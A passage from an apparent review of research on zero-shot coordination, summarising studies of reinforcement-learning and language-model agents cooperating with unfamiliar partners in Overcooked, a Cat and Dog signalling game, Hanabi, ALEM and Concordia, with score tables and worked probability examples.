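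*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to cooperation with people. It chooses pairs of layout and partner in which the agent earns a low return, instead of pairs with high regret. The lowest return may come from a kitchen where nobody can cook, as in the earlier example of a stove behind a wall. The researchers therefore generated 6,000 layouts and used a path-finding program to exclude impossible ones. The partners were frozen earlier versions of the agent.

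When paired with a program that imitates people, the agents trained by You and colleagues did better than agents trained by MAESTRO or in randomly chosen kitchens. In a study with 20 people, they did best in four of five unfamiliar layouts, but not in the hardest. You and colleagues argue that regret is unsuitable for cooperation, but the problem may be the estimate of regret rather than regret itself. Their version of MAESTRO relied on such an estimate and increasingly chose easy kitchens, and Mead and colleagues found similar failures of regret estimates in single-agent tasks. You and colleagues acknowledge that choosing pairs of kitchens and co-players with low returns can also select pairs that are too difficult to learn from, and that co-players drawn from earlier versions of one agent are rather alike.

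Generating useful kitchens is difficult in itself. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested four methods of choosing training kitchens, without giving the agents any varied partners. These were the best average scores on the five standard layouts, which the agents had not seen, when each agent played with a copy of itself:

| How the program chose training kitchens | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.2 |
| Replaying useful random kitchens (prioritised level replay) | 0.7 |
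| Replaying and editing them (ACCEL) | 0.6 |
| A learned generator (PAIRED) | 13.1 |
| Training on the test layouts themselves, for comparison | 216.8 |

About a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were impossible, and many others required long, inefficient routes. Jha and colleagues' generator avoided impossible kitchens, and they also trained for 3 billion steps, compared with about 400 million here. With unfamiliar partners, the agents trained with PAIRED often did only slightly better than a cook acting at random. But these agents could hardly cook with copies of themselves, so we can learn little from them about cooperating with new partners. The same was true of the poor cooks in Melting Pot.

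Some newer methods also generate partners during training. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* penalises entering certain states and describes this as creating "virtual environments", although the purpose is to make partners behave differently. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) creates partners that vary in competence and biases, and selects those with whom the agent's return varies most. If a pair either delivers a soup or fails, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is highest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1, so the rule avoids partners with whom the agent always fails or always succeeds. With a level generator, the same rule can select partners and kitchens together. The method performed consistently well against earlier methods in tests that included Ruhdorfer and colleagues' challenge.

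## Can language model agents work with unfamiliar co-players?

The agents in earlier sections learned each game by playing it, so their habits came from their training partners. A language model learns mainly from text that people wrote. It can read the rules of a game and start playing without practice or a regular partner. Software makes the model an agent by describing the situation in words and turning the model's reply into an action.

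Two language models from different companies are unfamiliar co-players in the sense that nobody trained them together. But they have learned from much of the same text, so they may already share conventions, such as putting things in alphabetical order. Names also matter. A reinforcement learning agent can treat nine levers as interchangeable, whereas a language model has to read a description of them, and the lever called "1" may stand out.

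### A signal with no agreed meaning

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether this shared background is enough. Their main test was Cat and Dog, a game from the research on off-belief learning. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and has to guess which it is. Alice has four options:

- turn on a light on Bob's side, at no cost
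- leave the light off, at no cost
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, which costs 5 points
- end the game, for 1 point

Bob then guesses or declines to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining earns half a point.

If both players know that "on" means "cat", they score 10 every time. But "on" could just as well mean "dog". Suppose that Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability p and always guesses. The pair then earns

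10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points on average. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 points for certain, so the light is the better choice only if p is above 0.75. Two strangers with no agreed code have a p of 0.5 and should remove the wall.

The models were told that their partner would be an independently developed agent and were asked to make choices that would work with one. Even so, pairs of models from different companies scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but still used the light to mean a cat and called this the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the light naturally meant a dog. Gemini 3 Pro always used the same code, so it did well with copies of itself.

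Hayler and colleagues also gave each model the same situation 100 times. When Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking played Alice, they turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob could not infer the animal from the light. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall when they played Alice and declined to guess from the light when they played Bob.

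The models' choices also changed with details that don't affect the payoffs. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often. When they translated the game into German, Qwen3-14B ended the game early more often.

A model that knows its partner is a copy of itself could score 10 by using the natural code, provided it has a stable idea of what that code is. When told that its partner was a copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75, but it turned the light on for both animals. It acted as if its partner could identify the animal from the light, even though the light was the same for both.

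### Does more reasoning help?

Many models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. With two smaller models, more effort tended to make things worse. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points at low effort and 0.86 at high effort, because it more often assumed a shared code that didn't exist. Three newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but by very different amounts:

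| Model playing Alice | Removes the wall, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 but removes the wall far less often. These are the newest models in the study, which did not include GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, so the rates may not hold for later models. The other studies described below used even older models.

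### Nine small tasks

Hayler and colleagues used nine tasks, each meant to isolate one difficulty of coordination. In the narrow tunnel, two agents have to swap ends, but the middle has room for only one. The task imitates a video of two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other. In the brittle bridge task, both agents must cross a bridge that collapses if they are on it together for too long. In other tasks, the players repeat a signalling game for ten rounds, which gives them time to establish a code.

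In most of these experiments, the models wrote programs instead of choosing moves one at a time. Each program contained instructions for both roles, so the researchers could pair it with itself, another program by the same model, or a program by a different model. The table gives averages over five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The last column shows the effect of a written statement of principles, described below.

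| Task | With itself | Same model, another program | Different model | Different model, with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Signalling, ten rounds | 96 | 76 | 25 | 36 |
| Signalling through randomly wired buttons, ten rounds | 73 | 55 | 51 | 44 |
| Card signalling, one best code | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Card signalling, two equally good codes | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
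| Brittle bridge | −185 | −86 | −147 | −93 |
| Narrow tunnel | −11 | −24 | −22 | −16 |
| Choosing matching cells in a grid | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Levers with scrambled numbers, ten rounds | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The loss with unfamiliar partners is largest in Cat and Dog and its ten-round relative, where success depends on what a signal means. Two programs written by the same model also often clashed, so having the same author doesn't guarantee that programs use the same signalling code. In the bridge task, some programs failed even when paired with themselves, so the results there provide little evidence about unfamiliar partners.

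Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 both had high failure rates in seven of the nine tasks when they chose their moves one at a time and each played with a copy of itself. These agents seemed to reason more robustly than the programs, but the two sets of tests are not directly comparable. To save money, the researchers paired different models this way only in Cat and Dog, a hint-giving game and a small version of Hanabi.

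### Conventions learned from people

The two card signalling games show when a shared background helps. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can play A, B or C. Playing B safely earns 8 points, while using A and C to signal the card can earn 10. In the version with two equally good codes, nearly all the programs used A for card 1 and C for card 2, matching the letters to the numbers in order. They averaged 9.5 points with unfamiliar co-players, more than the 8 that a method such as other-play would earn by playing B.

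In the original version, the only code that can earn 10 reverses alphabetical order, using A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some programs used this code and others used alphabetical order, and the average score with unfamiliar co-players fell to 6.5. In another test, agents could pick a lever worth 1.01 points or a slightly less valuable one marked with a big red arrow. Either choice would work if every agent made it, but Gemini 3 Pro picked the more valuable lever and Claude Opus 4.5 picked the marked one in all six runs.

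Translation can also change alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* ("dog") comes before *Katze* ("cat"). Even in English, the programs ordered the words differently. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they used "on" for a cat. Many others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they used "off" for a cat.

The models did best with hints that people would interpret in the same way. In the hint-giving game, each player holds several cards with two features, such as a letter and a number. One player shows a card from their own hand to point to a card in the other's. If none of their cards matches the target, a sensible player might show one that identifies it by elimination. Hayler and colleagues paired GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast in four such situations. The pairs succeeded in every game in three of the situations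 and in 92 per cent of games in the fourth, which combined elimination with partial similarity. Programs written by models did poorly at the same game because they relied on rules such as sorting the cards.

### Writing the principles down

If models can read rules, their developers can also give them short written advice on coordination, which Hayler and colleagues call a *coordination-friendly definition*. They propose that developers agree on one in advance, much as the designers in Hu and colleagues' account of other-play agree on a learning rule. In their first version, the agent must avoid any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. It checks for this by asking whether an equivalent signal would have worked as well, and whether the two players' roles could be swapped.

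In Cat and Dog, the statement was enough for every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 to score 5 points in every game. Without it, the twelve mixed pairings averaged 2.9. Showing the models examples of good coordination from three other games gave less reliable results. Each pairing played only five games, so the averages are rough.

The statement can also make agents too cautious. In the ten-round signalling game, removing the wall (or its equivalent) each time earns 50 points, while a pair that establishes a code early can earn nearly 100. Grok 4.1 Fast, paired with a copy of itself, averaged 96 points before it received the statement and 50 afterwards. On the brittle bridge, agents that had read the statement sometimes waited for each other to go first. The table shows a similar loss in the card game with two codes, where programs by different models no longer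 benefited from alphabetical order.

The researchers then had a model search for a better statement:

1. Grok 4.1 Fast writes a set of programs for a game without seeing any principles.
2. A critic, also a language model, revises each program to comply with a candidate statement.
3. The revised programs play each other, and their average score becomes the statement's score.
4. GPT-5.4 proposes a change to the statement, which survives if it improves the results.

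The winning statement was about a third as long as the handwritten one. It is an instruction to prefer actions that would still make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. The search used only Cat and Dog and the brittle bridge, but the winning statement also helped Grok 4.1 Fast when it chose its moves one at a time, and brought modest gains to mixed pairs of other models. Neither statement helped in the small version of Hanabi.

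### A more encouraging result in Hanabi

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of the full card game, seems to contradict these findings. It tested 17 language models in teams of two to five, with ten games for each team size. Most teams were copies of one model. The best models, including o3, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 out of 25 points when the software also listed what each player could deduce about the cards.

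The researchers then mixed Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini. When the models had to keep their own notes, teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored between these averages. By contrast, when the reinforcement learning agents that Hu and colleagues trained played with unfamiliar partners, their scores fell from about 24 points to 2.5.

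The result comes from a single pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call it preliminary. A mismatch would also be harder to detect in their test than in Cat and Dog, for several reasons.

The first is scoring. A Hanabi team loses a life when someone plays a wrong card, and the game ends when it has no lives left. Ramesh and colleagues let the team keep the points it had already earned, whereas researchers in zero-shot coordination normally give it zero. A team that reaches 14 points and then misreads a hint on its last life would score 14 under Ramesh and colleagues' rule and zero under the usual one. In Cat and Dog, one misunderstanding lowers the score by 20 points, from 10 to −10.

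The models also played at a level where conventions may hardly matter. Agents trained by off-belief learning can score nearly 21 points with no conventions, so a team that scores 11 or 15 is losing most of its points for other reasons. Keeping track of the game seems to be a large part of the problem, and two players who struggle to remember what is in their hands have little opportunity to clash over subtle signals. When o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to make their own deductions instead of receiving them from the software, their scores fell by about 3.7 points.

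Many people play Hanabi, and a hint such as "these cards are ones" has an obvious use early in the game. Models can learn from text how people use such hints, whereas no text explains what a light means in Cat and Dog. But they may learn only some of these conventions. In their small version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues traced many failures to a human convention that every hinted card should eventually be played. The player receiving a hint often assumed this convention when the player giving it had not followed it. That version allows only one life, and the team scores zero if it loses that life. The models did much worse than a simple reinforcement learning method that averages 7.7 of 9 points.

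Training can improve a model's play as well. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Hanabi moves that a language model had rated. Its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points, and its win rate in an unrelated group guessing task rose from 61 to 73 per cent. In both tests the model played with copies of itself, so the results don't show whether the training would help it play with unfamiliar partners.

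### Mixed teams in a larger world

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, built ALEM, a game in which agents can talk and so should be able to agree on a code. Three agents explore a two-dimensional world where they gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some tasks require two or three agents to act at the same moment, while others require one agent to start a job and another to finish it soon afterwards. The game redraws these requirements in each episode, so agents can't memorise them.

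The agents can send messages and keep private notes. Each has a speciality, such as mining. On the hardest setting, a specialist always succeeds at its own job, while other agents succeed at that job 10 per cent of the time. The score has two parts, ordinary progress and coordinated tasks, each given as a percentage of the maximum.

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models in teams of copies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Qwen 3.6 and Llama 3 families. Being good at the game did not guarantee good coordination. These are some of the scores on the hardest setting:

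| Team | Ordinary progress | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 |

Without messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, while its score for ordinary progress fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. Its agents used messages to propose targets, assign jobs and agree on timing.

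The researchers then formed six mixed teams and compared each with the average of its three models' scores in teams of copies:

| Mixed team | Change in ordinary progress | Change in coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Three sizes of Gemma 4 | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | +2.0 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 27B | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B | +1.8 | −3.0 |
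| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | −0.1 | −6.9 |
| The same three models in other roles | +1.0 | −3.3 |

All six teams coordinated worse than their baseline, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The team from a single model family had the smallest drop. This is consistent with one possible explanation that Tessera and colleagues suggest, which is that models from different companies communicate and plan differently.

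But mixed teams could fall below this baseline even if their members understood each other perfectly. Suppose a task needs all three agents, and three models do their part with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Teams of copies succeed with probabilities 0.9³ = 0.73, 0.5³ = 0.125 and 0.125, which average 0.33. The mixed team succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.23. Whenever the probabilities differ, the mixed team does worse than the average, because the strongest model no longer has two equally strong partners. In Hanabi, a strong player can add points on its own turns, so a mixed team is more likely to score near the average.

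The comparison also depends on which model plays which role. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0 for coordination when Gemini was the warrior and 8.6 when it was the miner. Each team played only 10 or 20 games, and Tessera and colleagues treat these results as initial evidence.

### Strangers who want something else

The players in all these games share a goal, but the 2024 Concordia contest tested language model agents in situations where interests partly conflict. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The contest followed the design of Melting Pot but used language instead of a grid. Agents say what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens.

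The agents faced five types of situation. In one, merchants haggled over fruit. In another, workers could win higher wages if enough of them went on strike, but anyone who kept working still got paid. The others involved friends choosing a pub, villages negotiating an alliance, and contestants on a reality show. As in Melting Pot, an agent's copies were sometimes in the majority and sometimes outnumbered by unfamiliar agents.

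All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so their entries differed only in the software around it. On 14 held-out scenarios, the average score was 0.43 on a scale from the lowest possible result to the highest. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. The organisers had labelled each scenario in advance with the abilities it seemed to require, and scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower on those labelled as requiring agents to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour.

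Several participants reported much higher scores during development than in the final test, which suggests they had overfitted to the public scenarios. But the final test changed both the setting and the co-players, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to unfamiliar co-players. The last round, in which the top five entries and the baseline agent played with one another, gives clearer evidence that co-players matter. The entry previously ranked fourth won, and the previous leader came last, behind the baseline.

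### Acting on what one knows about a partner

In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) found that language model agents often fail to use what they have learned about a partner's habits. For example, a cook may correctly infer that its partner has started washing plates but still carry on with its own plan to wash plates. The researchers measure this with the *belief-action gap*, the share of decisions in which the agent is right about the partner's current task but chooses or continues a task that doesn't complement it.

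Their agent uses GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 to choose tasks and a separate program to track the partner. The program uses Bayes' rule to infer the partner's current task from its moves. If this estimate is confident and stable but the partner does something very unlikely under it, the program interrupts the agent's current task.

Suppose the program assigns a 90 per cent probability to the partner chopping and the remaining 10 per cent to plating. The partner then walks to the plates, which a chopper would do with probability 0.05 and a plater with probability 0.8. The low probability of 0.05 triggers an interruption. The probability of plating rises to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 64 per cent, and the language model chooses a new task using the updated probabilities.

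Goel and colleagues tested the agent in three Overcooked layouts with 12 unfamiliar partners that preferred different jobs. In the open layout, it identified the partner's task correctly 79 per cent of the time, and ProAgent, an earlier language model agent, did so 78 per cent of the time. But its belief-action gap was 20 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for ProAgent. With partners that preferred plating and washing, it averaged 1,533 points, compared with 732 for ProAgent.

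The agent was less successful elsewhere. In a layout where neither cook can finish a soup alone, it scored almost nothing. Across nine combinations of layout and partner group, the better of two agents trained by reinforcement learning beat both versions of the language model agent in seven, though one of these was nearly a tie. Using GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-4o made no consistent difference.

Much of the benefit in the open layout seems to come from reconsidering plans often enough. An agent that replanned every ten steps averaged 1,490 points there with the same partners, but it interrupted its work 43 times per game, while the agent that replanned only after something unexpected happened did so twice. Both agents chose tasks from a fixed list that the researchers wrote by hand, and neither played with people.
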